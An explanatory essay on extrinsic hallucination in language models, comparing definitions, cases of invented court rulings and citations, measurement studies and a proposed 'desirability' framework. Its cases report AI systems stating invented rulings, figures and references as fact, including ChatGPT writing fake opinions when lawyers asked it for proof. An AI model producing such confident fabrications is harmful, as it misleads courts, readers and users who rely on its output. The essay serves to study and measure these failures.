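# Extrinsic hallucination and the desirability of generative AI outputs: how to define, measure and influence them

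## What extrinsic hallucinations are and why they damage trust

An extrinsic hallucination is a statement in a generative AI model's output that neither the input nor a chosen reference supports, and that the input does not contradict. The reference may be a source text, the model's training data or established facts. Typical examples are an invented court ruling and a percentage that no study measured. In January 2024, Krishna Ronanki, Beatriz Cabrero-Daniel and Christian Berger proposed judging outputs by their "desirability", which includes format and relevance to the task as well as factual accuracy. Extrinsic hallucination is mainly a failure of accuracy, and readers can easily miss it.

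### How a language model produces text

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples its developers trained it on. A language model is a generative model for text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, called the training data, and split it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable.

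When someone uses the model, the same prediction runs in a loop. The model receives a prompt, which is the instruction or question that a user or developer has written, together with its context: documents, search results, earlier turns of the conversation and whatever else comes with the prompt. From all this it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again for the text that is now one token longer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

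P(answer | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | input, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in". The years 2019, 2020 and 2021 all fit, and the model assigns each some probability without looking up the date. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a basic cause of hallucination is that training on next-token prediction favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text. Developers can attach a search engine to the model, but the pages it finds are added to the context, and the model still writes the answer by predicting one token at a time.

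### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from summarization to illustrate the usual division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. The source text says that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. The sentence "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is an extrinsic hallucination, because the source mentions trials but not China.

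A reader who has the source can catch the wrong year by comparing two sentences, but has to look elsewhere to check the sentence about China, which may turn out to be true. Ji and colleagues count even true additions as extrinsic hallucinations, and note that these can make a text more informative. Alternative definitions use a further reference, such as the training data or established facts, to separate supported additions from unsupported ones.

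Both kinds can appear in one short summary. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a paper he co-wrote in 2018, a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. According to the summary, the paper dated from 2019 and proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The wrong year contradicts the paper, while the finding about memory is an invention on a subject the study never covered.

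The word "hallucination" first had a more positive meaning in computing. Ji and colleagues trace it to computer vision, where Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it for adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image. Image captioning researchers later used it for objects that a system reported but that weren't in the picture, which is close to its present sense for text. Ji and colleagues defend the word because hallucinated text seems to be based on something real, much as a psychological hallucination feels real to the person who has it.

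The term "hallucination" has stuck, although critics think the comparison with human hallucination is misleading. They argue that people who hallucinate perceive something, whereas a language model has no perception that could go wrong and produces true and false sentences by the same process. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued along these lines in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They preferred "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for truth. Others favour "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. Kim, Jeong and colleagues use it alongside "hallucination" in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025).

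### Invented content in courts, consultancies and journals

Whatever they are called, invented statements are hard for readers to spot because the model produces them by the same process and in the same style as correct ones. Illingworth's 27% is a good example because an exact figure suggests that somebody measured something. He admits that he caught it only because the paper was his own. Anyone else would have had to check the paper, and most people read a summary to avoid opening the original.

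The best-documented cases come from courts, because judges put in writing what went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for legal research. They filed at least six decisions that no court had issued, with invented quotations, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on the fake opinions. The case shows that a reader who doubts an output and asks the same model for proof may get more invented material.

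Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material by November 23, 2026, according to Amanda Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so his count omits hallucinations that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, writes Nadia Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These people have no lawyer to check the model's output before it reaches the judge.

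Training does not always help, though. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Not all of these involve hallucinations, but in one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another English case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, which would mean that lawyers can pick up invented cases without opening a chatbot.

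People who never used the model often have to check its output. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites a January ruling by Judge Linda Kevins of New York, who warned that hallucinations in legal briefs waste the time and money of both the court and the opposing party. They also attribute invented opinions to real judges. However, Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

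Consulting firms have sold or published invented material under their own names. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the fee for a government report worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, had found that the report cited nonexistent academic works. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on the use of AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what it said about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The report had been online since October 2025.

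InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) reports what GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, found when it examined the KPMG report's 45 citations. Five pointed to real sources, 28 used the names of real organisations or articles but had altered titles and invented details, and 12 were too vague to verify. GPTZero concluded that AI caused the errors, but KPMG was still investigating when it withdrew the report, and The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) qualifies the claim with "apparently". Illingworth estimates that asking for and opening an original source takes about two minutes. At that rate, one person could have gone through all 45 citations in an hour and a half, so it is rather hard to excuse leaving the report up for eight months.

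Researchers can estimate the scale of the problem in science. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They searched for each cited title in two bibliographic databases, cleaned up the entries that had no match, and tried those again on Google Scholar. Some real references still fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the excess over the failure rate from before language models came into wide use.

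By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences. The projected total for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated citations. The method cannot identify individual fake references, but it is conservative in that it counts a real title with wrong details as genuine. Many papers had a few fake references and hardly any had mostly fake ones, so readers cannot protect themselves by avoiding a handful of bad authors.

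Harm from hallucinations is less well documented in medicine. Kim and colleagues surveyed 70 clinicians from 15 specialties, of whom 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The survey was small and covered experience and opinion, not how often harm occurs.

### Newer models invent fewer references

Much of this evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced. The best counter-evidence is *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), in which Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over the models' release dates. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. On this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had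 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

Findings about invented references are among those now out of date. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and looked up every work cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely fabricate citations, "though some models still do".

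Court records suggest the same trend. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise, since he finds cases through referrals and searches, and more than a month of the fourth quarter remained. But AI use in legal work has meanwhile grown, so a drop in bad filings would be a real improvement. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

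According to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report by Губайловский in the Russian magazine TechInsider, an effect lasts about 16 months on average. However, about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication, so the average describes only those that went away and doesn't predict when the rest will. The findings that Queen and Zou class as merely weakened include invented names of software packages and hallucinations in niche subjects, where readers are least likely to notice them.

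Even a low hallucination rate can also add up over a long document. If a model invented one citation in a hundred, independently each time, a report with 45 citations would have about a 36% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁵) of containing at least one invented citation. At one in a thousand, the chance would still be above 4%. A reader who has seen a hundred good citations in a row has probably stopped looking them up.

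### Trust that rests on checking

*From Hallucination to Reliability* argues that trust can rest on how people check outputs, even if models keep hallucinating. Reliability is then a property of the whole process that takes a statement from the model to someone who acts on it. This view is attractive because good checking can make up for a higher hallucination rate. If a model invents a share h of its statements and checking catches a share c of the inventions, then h × (1 − c) gets through. If a model invents 10% of its statements and checking catches 95% of those, 0.5% gets through. An unchecked model that invents only 1% lets through twice as much.

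There are good ways to check citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) verified 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models agreed on a citation. However, this filter also discards real but obscure works that only one or two models produced. Lawyers have a more direct check, because the Free Law Project, the organisation Hicks writes for, builds free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records.

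The weak point of the argument is c, because many institutions check little. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, get past its moderators, who do not set out to audit reference lists. Journals have less excuse, but when the team followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into print, 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the published versions. By these estimates, moderation catches about a fifth of non-existent citations, and editing and peer review catch about a seventh.

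Citations are also relatively easy to check, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. Checking whether the work supports the claim takes longer, and some claims have no public record to check against. UBS itself had to point out that KPMG's account of it was wrong. A check must also use a source independent of the claim, which is becoming harder to guarantee. According to InternetUA, false claims from the KPMG report had already reached ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so someone who asks a chatbot to confirm one of them may get the same false claim back.

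## Deciding what counts as an extrinsic hallucination

Whether a statement is an extrinsic hallucination depends on whether an evaluator checks it against the source text, the training data or established facts. The same statement can be a hallucination when checked against one of these and acceptable when checked against another.

Many papers never name the reference they check outputs against. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) note in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers share no definition of hallucination and that the proportion of papers defining it has fallen steadily since 2021. The word first meant text unfaithful to a source. It later came to include text that is false about the world, and then text that conflicts with instructions or contradicts itself. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

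### The source text

Summaries are usually checked against the document they summarize. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the input document, even if that part was true. They allowed paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the text. One article they used covered the London mayoral race without giving the year, and a model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016. The year was an extrinsic hallucination because the article didn't support it.

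Ji and colleagues follow the same approach in their survey. They even consider it a form of hallucination when a model recites a real email address that it memorised during training, because the address does not appear in the input. The address would be fully supported if it were checked against the training data instead.

Maynez and colleagues tried their definition on 500 BBC articles. Three annotators compared each article with one-sentence summaries from four systems and with the journalist's own. All three marked at least one word in common as hallucinated in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' figure is high partly because their "summaries" were the articles' introductory sentences, which often contained facts missing from the rest of the article. It may also be high because people who know a subject add to a text when they summarise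 it.

Maynez and colleagues argued that adding information that isn't in the source document is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary. Few additions by the summarization systems they tested met this standard, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. These systems date from 2020 or earlier, so that percentage is a poor guide to current models.

### The training data

Ziwei Ji, the survey's first author, later co-wrote *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which instead defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. *HalluLens* distinguishes this from factuality, which is correctness against an established outside source.

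Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about when the latest Summer Olympics took place. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. They call this answer a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the model correctly reproduced what it had learned. An answer of Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would have been an extrinsic hallucination.

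In another example, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and the model describes a well-known shop with unique collections. No such shop exists, so the training data contain nothing about it and the description is an extrinsic hallucination. The reverse of the Tokyo case is also possible. Suppose a model is given a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. If it answers Paris, it is right about the world but has hallucinated intrinsically.

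The practical argument for separating the two failures is that they need different remedies. A developer can correct the Tokyo answer by giving the model newer documents. Preventing the Storyhouse answer requires a model that can detect when it lacks the relevant information and decline to answer. Bang and colleagues also point out that the training data are a reference internal to the model, whereas people may disagree about what is true.

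Under this separation, a model that repeats a common misconception from its training data has not hallucinated, and neither has a model that makes a controversial claim with some support in that data. *HalluLens* therefore classes TruthfulQA, a popular test built around such misconceptions, as a test of factuality. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), by contrast, counts persistent falsehoods that come from outdated information or myths as factual hallucinations, although it distinguishes them from random inventions.

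Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, also use the training data as their reference, and explicitly exempt events after the training cutoff. They assume that the training data include all of Wikipedia, so a wrong answer about anything Wikipedia covers is an extrinsic hallucination. They define an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts or "oversteps" the input. If the input dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true.

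Hajji and colleagues use the Google example to argue against the older contrast between faithfulness and factuality. They think that, under this contrast, every true output counts as faithful. That criticism is unfair to Maynez and colleagues, whose annotators judged faithfulness and truth in separate rounds.

The word "oversteps" matters more in practice, because it makes invented details in a summary intrinsic rather than extrinsic hallucinations. Bang and colleagues also extend intrinsic hallucination to content that the input does not support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows them and applies the label even to true statements that go beyond the supplied context. An output that clearly counted as an extrinsic hallucination in 2020 can therefore be classed as intrinsic in a 2026 paper.

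### Established facts

In *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lilian Weng (2024) also starts from the training data but considers searching it for every output impractical. She therefore treats the data as a proxy for world knowledge and asks whether an output is factual and can be verified from outside sources. She adds that a model should admit when it does not know a fact.

This substitution is convenient, but it removes the exemption for outdated answers. The Tokyo answer becomes an extrinsic hallucination because the world has changed, even though the model has not. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) contains a real case from an existing test set. A model stated that 19 EU member states use the euro, and the annotators marked this as an error and gave 20 as the correct number. Nineteen was right until the end of 2022, so the model may well have learned it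 from accurate text.

*Prompt Smells* (Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and Berger, 2024) uses the term "extrinsic hallucinations" more loosely. It calls them a critical limitation of generative AI, but then describes hallucinations in general, as unrealistic or nonsensical content that is "often inconsistent with the provided context or training data". Other researchers classify content that contradicts the context as intrinsic hallucination. This matters little in a short paper about badly written prompts, but counting extrinsic hallucinations requires a narrower definition.

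### One summary under five definitions

Suppose a news article reports that the European Central Bank has left its main interest rate unchanged. A model whose training data end in mid-2022 summarises the article as follows: "The European Central Bank, based in Frankfurt, has raised its main interest rate. Nineteen countries use the euro. The bank expects the decision to cost the average household €312 a year."

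The article doesn't mention Frankfurt, the number of countries or any cost to households. Frankfurt is correct, the number of countries is outdated, and the model made up the €312 cost. The rate rise contradicts the article.

| Definition | Frankfurt (true addition) | €312 (invented) | Nineteen countries (outdated) | Rate rise (contradicts the article) | Extrinsic | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
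| Source text: Maynez and colleagues, Ji and colleagues | extrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic | 3 | 4 |
| Training data: Bang and colleagues | intrinsic | both | intrinsic | intrinsic | 1 | 4 |
| Training data: Hajji and colleagues | intrinsic | both | intrinsic | intrinsic | 1 | 4 |
| Established facts: Weng | none | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic | 2 | 3 |
| Context or training data: Ronanki and colleagues | none | extrinsic | none | extrinsic | 2 | 2 |

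The invented cost is both intrinsic and extrinsic in the two middle rows because neither the article nor the training data supports it. Weng calls the intrinsic kind "in-context hallucination". The last row depends on how one reads "inconsistent". Here, a statement is inconsistent if it contradicts the article or has no support in the training data. A broader reading would count more statements as hallucinations.

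Depending on the definition, the summary contains one to three extrinsic hallucinations and two to four hallucinations in total. Much of the difference comes from the true addition and the outdated fact. The invented cost and the rate rise count as hallucinations of some kind under all five definitions.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the criterion matters for real answers. Many tests compare a model's answer with a short reference answer, often just a name or a date. Call the answer a, the reference answers R, and any single claim in the answer c. The paper formalises two ways of labelling the answer as hallucinated:

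- Reference faithfulness: at least one claim c is not supported by R.
- Factual correctness: at least one claim c contradicts R, or is a specific factual claim that is false.

The two criteria give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks is a hallucination only under the first criterion.

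The team collected three small models' answers to 300 questions, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second annotator independently labelled a third of them, and the two agreed well. The team then gave the answers to seven judge models, which are language models that grade other models' output, and varied the criterion in the judges' instructions.

In one of the largest changes, GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated under the faithfulness criterion and 59% under the factual one, while the human annotator had found 51%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate barely changed, from 54% to 52%, so how a judge interprets the instruction also matters. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, a more detailed prompt made no detectable difference unless the criterion changed too. Judges flagged 53% of correct answers, but only 23% once the extra material was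 removed. A reader who didn't know the criterion could mistake the gap between 99% and 59% for a difference between two models.

### Summaries, open questions and fiction

The source text is the natural reference for a summary, because readers assume that everything in a summary comes from it. Even a true addition can therefore mislead them. If a summary of a patient's record mentions the usual dose of a drug, a nurse may take it for the dose this patient receives. Ji and colleagues report that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarization and in text generated from data tables, and higher in dialogue, where developers also want to keep users engaged. A general reader might still welcome a true addition to a news summary, such as the word "Frankfurt". An evaluator can count true additions separately from false ones while still recording that they are absent from the article.

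Open questions usually come without a source text to check the answer against. Most people who ask one want to know how things stand now, so established facts are a better reference than the training data. An answer can match the training data and still lead someone to book the wrong flight. For a developer, though, the training data are more informative. If a model gives a wrong answer that its training data support, it needs newer or better data. If the training data contain the right answer and the model still gets it wrong, more data of the same kind may not help.

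Fiction requires invention, so checking every sentence against the world makes little sense. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) accepts additions in creative writing and dialogue as long as they fit general world knowledge and introduce no false facts. Those conditions work for a chatbot but would rule out most novels. It is better to check fiction against the story itself and whatever the user has specified. If a character is an only child in chapter one and has a sister in chapter three, the model has contradicted its input, even though both characters are invented.

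Questions about fiction are harder because the correct answer can differ between the story and the real world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage listing Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open questions might accept it as true.

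### Where each reference fails

People outside the company that built a model can rarely search its training data. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traced errors back to training text, notes that only one of the models it examined, OLMo, came with public training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing their questions from Wikipedia, on the reasonable assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. But Wikipedia is only part of a model's training data, and by their own rule, a statement supported anywhere in that data isn't an extrinsic hallucination. A check against Wikipedia alone may therefore flag statements that have support elsewhere.

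Full access to the training data would not settle every case. In *HALoGEN*, many of the nonexistent software packages that models named appeared in training corpora, up to about 72% in one case. If appearing there counts as support, these names are not hallucinations, though a programmer who tried to install one of the packages would reasonably say they are.

Established facts are easier to look up, but they can change. Bulgaria became the twenty-first country to adopt the euro in January 2026, so an evaluator whose answer key still lists 20 will mark a correct answer as a hallucination. When a fact is disputed, the evaluator has to choose an authority or leave the statement unresolved.

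Source texts can be incomplete or wrong. A short reference answer omits nearly everything that is true about its subject, which is why the faithfulness criterion flagged so many good answers in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues. If a source contains a mistake, a faithful summary repeats it, and a model that silently corrects it counts as hallucinating. Most readers would probably want the model to report the source's claim and add that it looks wrong, but a single label of "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated" cannot describe that response well.

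Liu and colleagues try to bring all these cases under one definition. The evaluator specifies a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and marks each claim in the output as true, false or unknown in that world. An output is hallucinated if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a model's output includes the claim that Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. They mark this claim as unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination.

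An extrinsic hallucination in a summary is typically a statement on a subject the source never mentions. If the source is the reference world, the truth of such a statement is unknown, so Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't count it as a hallucination unless the evaluator adds a rule that anything missing from the source is false. Their checklist is more useful than their definition. They ask evaluators to specify the reference, what the model could see of it, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. For open questions, they recommend a limited and dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, since no complete reference exists.

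### Choosing and recording the reference

A workable rule is to check a statement against whatever readers will assume it is based on. For a summary, this is the document being summarized. For a general question, it is the state of the world on the day of the answer, and for a story, it is the plot so far and the user's instructions. A developer who wants to know what a model failed to learn should instead check its output against the training data, or say what they used as a substitute.

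Evaluators should write this choice down before they check any output, because it is tempting to excuse an addition they like once they have seen it. They should also record the version or date of the reference, what information the model had access to, which source prevails in a conflict, and how to treat true additions and statements that nobody can verify. If a judge model does the labelling, Valjakka and colleagues recommend first comparing its labels with a small set labelled by people. Both must apply the same criterion.

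Giving each statement two marks instead of one also helps. The first records whether the input supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The second records whether the statement is true, false or unresolved against established facts. In the summary of the bank's decision, "Frankfurt" would be "neither, true", the €312 and the nineteen countries would both be "neither, false", and the rate rise would be "contradicts, false". The summary therefore has three extrinsic hallucinations against the article and two against established facts. Counting them against the training data would require a third mark, which most evaluators have no way to assign.

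## Defining a desirable output by accuracy, format and relevance

A summary can be free of hallucinations and still be useless to the person who asked for it if it runs to ten pages or covers the wrong decision by the bank. Ronanki and colleagues introduced desirability to cover such failures as well. They define it as "a quality property of GenAI outputs that depends on three factors": "the accuracy or correctness of the information in the output", adherence to "the ideal format for the output", and relevance to "the specific context of the task or instruction given through the prompt".

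Ronanki and colleagues propose this definition but do not test it. They presented their three-page paper as a poster at CAIN, a conference on AI engineering, in Lisbon on April 15, 2024. They concede that no single definition can fully capture desirability, but believe that theirs is "the most comprehensive one available to date". That is hard to assess because they do not compare it with any other.

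### A Python function for the area of a circle

Ronanki and colleagues apply the definition to a short Python function called "calculate_area". It takes the radius r of a circle and returns the area πr², using π to five decimal places.

They define accuracy as how well the output matches reality or the truth, and rate the code's accuracy high because its calculation and value of π are both right. The shortened π makes the area of a circle with a one-kilometre radius about 2.7 square metres too small, which is harmless for most purposes. On format, the code follows Python's rules for defining a function, is properly indented and is easy to read. They consider the code highly relevant if the task was to write a Python function that calculates a circle's area from its radius. This condition is necessary because they show the output without a prompt, and nobody can judge relevance from the output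 alone.

Some faults fall under only one of accuracy, format and relevance. A function that uses 3 for π fails only on accuracy, and one that correctly calculates a circumference the user didn't ask for fails only on relevance. But a badly indented line of Python can fail on both format and accuracy, because Python uses indentation to determine which lines belong to a function, and the error can make the result wrong. An evaluator who scores the three separately may therefore penalise one mistake twice.

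Accuracy here means agreement with established facts, which does not suit every task. In the earlier summary of the European Central Bank's decision, adding "Frankfurt" would not reduce accuracy because the detail is true, even though the source does not support it. An evaluator of summaries therefore has to check them against the source text instead.

### Influences on desirability or parts of it

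The phrase "depends on" could mean that accuracy, format and relevance influence desirability, or that desirability consists of them. Ronanki and colleagues describe them as influences in the abstract but treat them as components in the circle example.

An experiment can test whether accuracy, format and relevance influence desirability only if desirability is defined separately from them, for example as whether users accept an output. A researcher could then vary the accuracy of outputs and measure how acceptance changes. The effect might be small, given how many lawyers have accepted invented rulings. If the three are instead parts of desirability, an accurate output is more desirable by definition, so an experiment cannot test that claim.

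When judging outputs, it is better to treat accuracy, format and relevance as parts of desirability. An invented ruling does not become desirable because a lawyer accepts it. But the definition then needs a rule for combining the parts, and Ronanki and colleagues do not say whether a perfect format can make up for a false statement.

### Who decides what is ideal

Ronanki and colleagues note that earlier work had mentioned desirable outputs only briefly. They cite *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Liu and Chilton, 2022), which describes prompt engineering as a search for prompts that produce desired outcomes. It adds in half a sentence, citing another paper, that what is desirable "is dependent upon the end task and end user". Unlike the three-part definition, this remark mentions the user.

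Liu and Chilton's own data suggest that the user matters a great deal. Two people with backgrounds in media arts and art practice looked at 143 grids of nine images and marked any image that was significantly better or worse than the rest. They agreed on 71.3% of the images, but that is almost exactly what chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.0013. Liu and Chilton attribute this to the subjective nature of the task.

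Accuracy is also hard to apply to many images. A picture of "love in the abstract style", for example, can't be checked against reality. When the generator produced some pictures of a website with no website in them, Liu and Chilton called the result "neither correct nor incorrect", because the subject may have clashed with the requested style.

"Ideal" in "ideal format" raises the same difficulty. Python has published formatting guidelines, which makes the circle function an easy case. Most letters, summaries and reports have no such standard, so somebody has to set one, and the people involved may want different things. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A developer instructs the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI wants the model to give the distance in kilometres and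 mention that it can't answer in miles. It counts giving the kilometres without comment as a violation because this misleads the user. The developer therefore sets the format, but the user is entitled to know about the restriction.

Sometimes the recipient is another program. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for code that counts the islands in a grid of zeros and ones. They required a single JSON object, a data structure that programs can read, with no text around it. One model wrote out some reasoning first. Its algorithm earned top marks, but the testing program could not read the answer and never ran the code, whereas a human reader would have skipped the reasoning.

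### The Java program nobody wanted

Ronanki and colleagues give an example that does not fit their definition. If a user writes "Write a program that calculates the area of a circle", the model may write it in Java instead of Python. They say this affects the desirability of the output.

The table compares this program with three other possible responses to the same prompt, from a user who wants Python but hasn't said so.

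| Output | Accurate | Well formatted | Does what the prompt asks | Meets the user's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Python program | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct Java program | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Python program for the circumference | yes | yes | no | no |
| Python program that uses 3 for π | no | yes | yes | no |

The Java program is as desirable as the Python one under the three-part definition. Its only shortcoming is that it isn't what the user had in mind. Ronanki and colleagues use that standard elsewhere in the paper, where they call an output "desired" if it aligns with the user's expectations and "undesired" if it doesn't.

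If the model receives only that one sentence, it cannot know that the user wants Python, even if the programming language counts as part of the ideal format. One could still defend the definition for longer conversations, because it refers to a "specific context". If the user has been discussing a Python project with the model for an hour, a Java program ignores that context and is less relevant.

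Ronanki and colleagues need the user's expectations as a standard because they want to trace undesirable outputs to prompt smells, which are features of a prompt, such as vagueness, that suggest a problem. If the wording of the prompt were the only standard, a vague prompt would be easier to satisfy than a precise one, so vagueness could hardly make an output less desirable.

Expectations cannot be the only standard either, because people sometimes expect to hear something false. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. A model that agreed would meet the user's expectations, but OpenAI rules this out.

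It is more informative to record separately whether the output does what the prompt asks and whether it does what the user wanted. If the output follows the prompt but is not what the user wanted, as with the Java program, the user should rewrite the prompt. If it does not follow the prompt, the model is more likely to be at fault.

### What the three parts leave out

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which sorts people's wishes into categories of values, offers a rough check on the choice of accuracy, format and relevance. Truthfulness ranked first, at 49%, followed by a category that combines helpfulness with friendship and love (23%), then utility and politeness (22% each). People most often rejected influence on users' opinions, including bias (18%).

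Accuracy covers the most common wish, and relevance covers much of utility. Politeness and neutrality do not clearly fit any of the three criteria, although an evaluator could count a polite tone as part of the format. Format is not among the most common wishes, but a study that codes values would probably miss it.

Completeness is part of relevance if relevance means how fully an output does its task. Suppose a user asks for all the side effects of a drug and gets three of the ten on the leaflet. Every statement is true and on topic, but the task is only partly done. Ronanki and colleagues describe relevance more loosely, as how well the output relates to the task, and the short list would score well by that definition. An omission can also mislead. OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying.

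References affect both format and accuracy. The format criterion covers whether an answer has references in the required places, and the accuracy criterion covers whether the cited works exist and support the claims. If nobody asked for references, an answer without them can fully meet the criteria for accuracy, format and relevance, but the reader has no easy way to check it. Anyone who intends to act on an answer should therefore make references part of the required format.

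Admitting uncertainty can count as part of accuracy if the evaluator treats a statement's confidence as part of its claim. OpenAI describes a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. The answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" may well be true, but OpenAI classes it as a violation. The acceptable answer says that such dizziness is typically due to this condition, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and recommends seeing a doctor if it happens often or is severe. The symptoms support "typically" but not a diagnosis. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version of the Model Spec has a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises.

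Safety is the hardest quality to fit into this definition. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) lists five requirements for generated content, though Gu does not consider the list complete. The content should be truthful and identifiable as AI output, and it should not be toxic, follow harmful instructions or reveal training data. Accuracy covers truthfulness, and an evaluator could make a label or watermark part of the format. The other three do not fit naturally under accuracy, format or relevance. If a user asks how to build a bomb, accurate and well-formatted instructions would be relevant, and so fully desirable under the definition. A real person's private address, reproduced from the training data, would also meet the definition.

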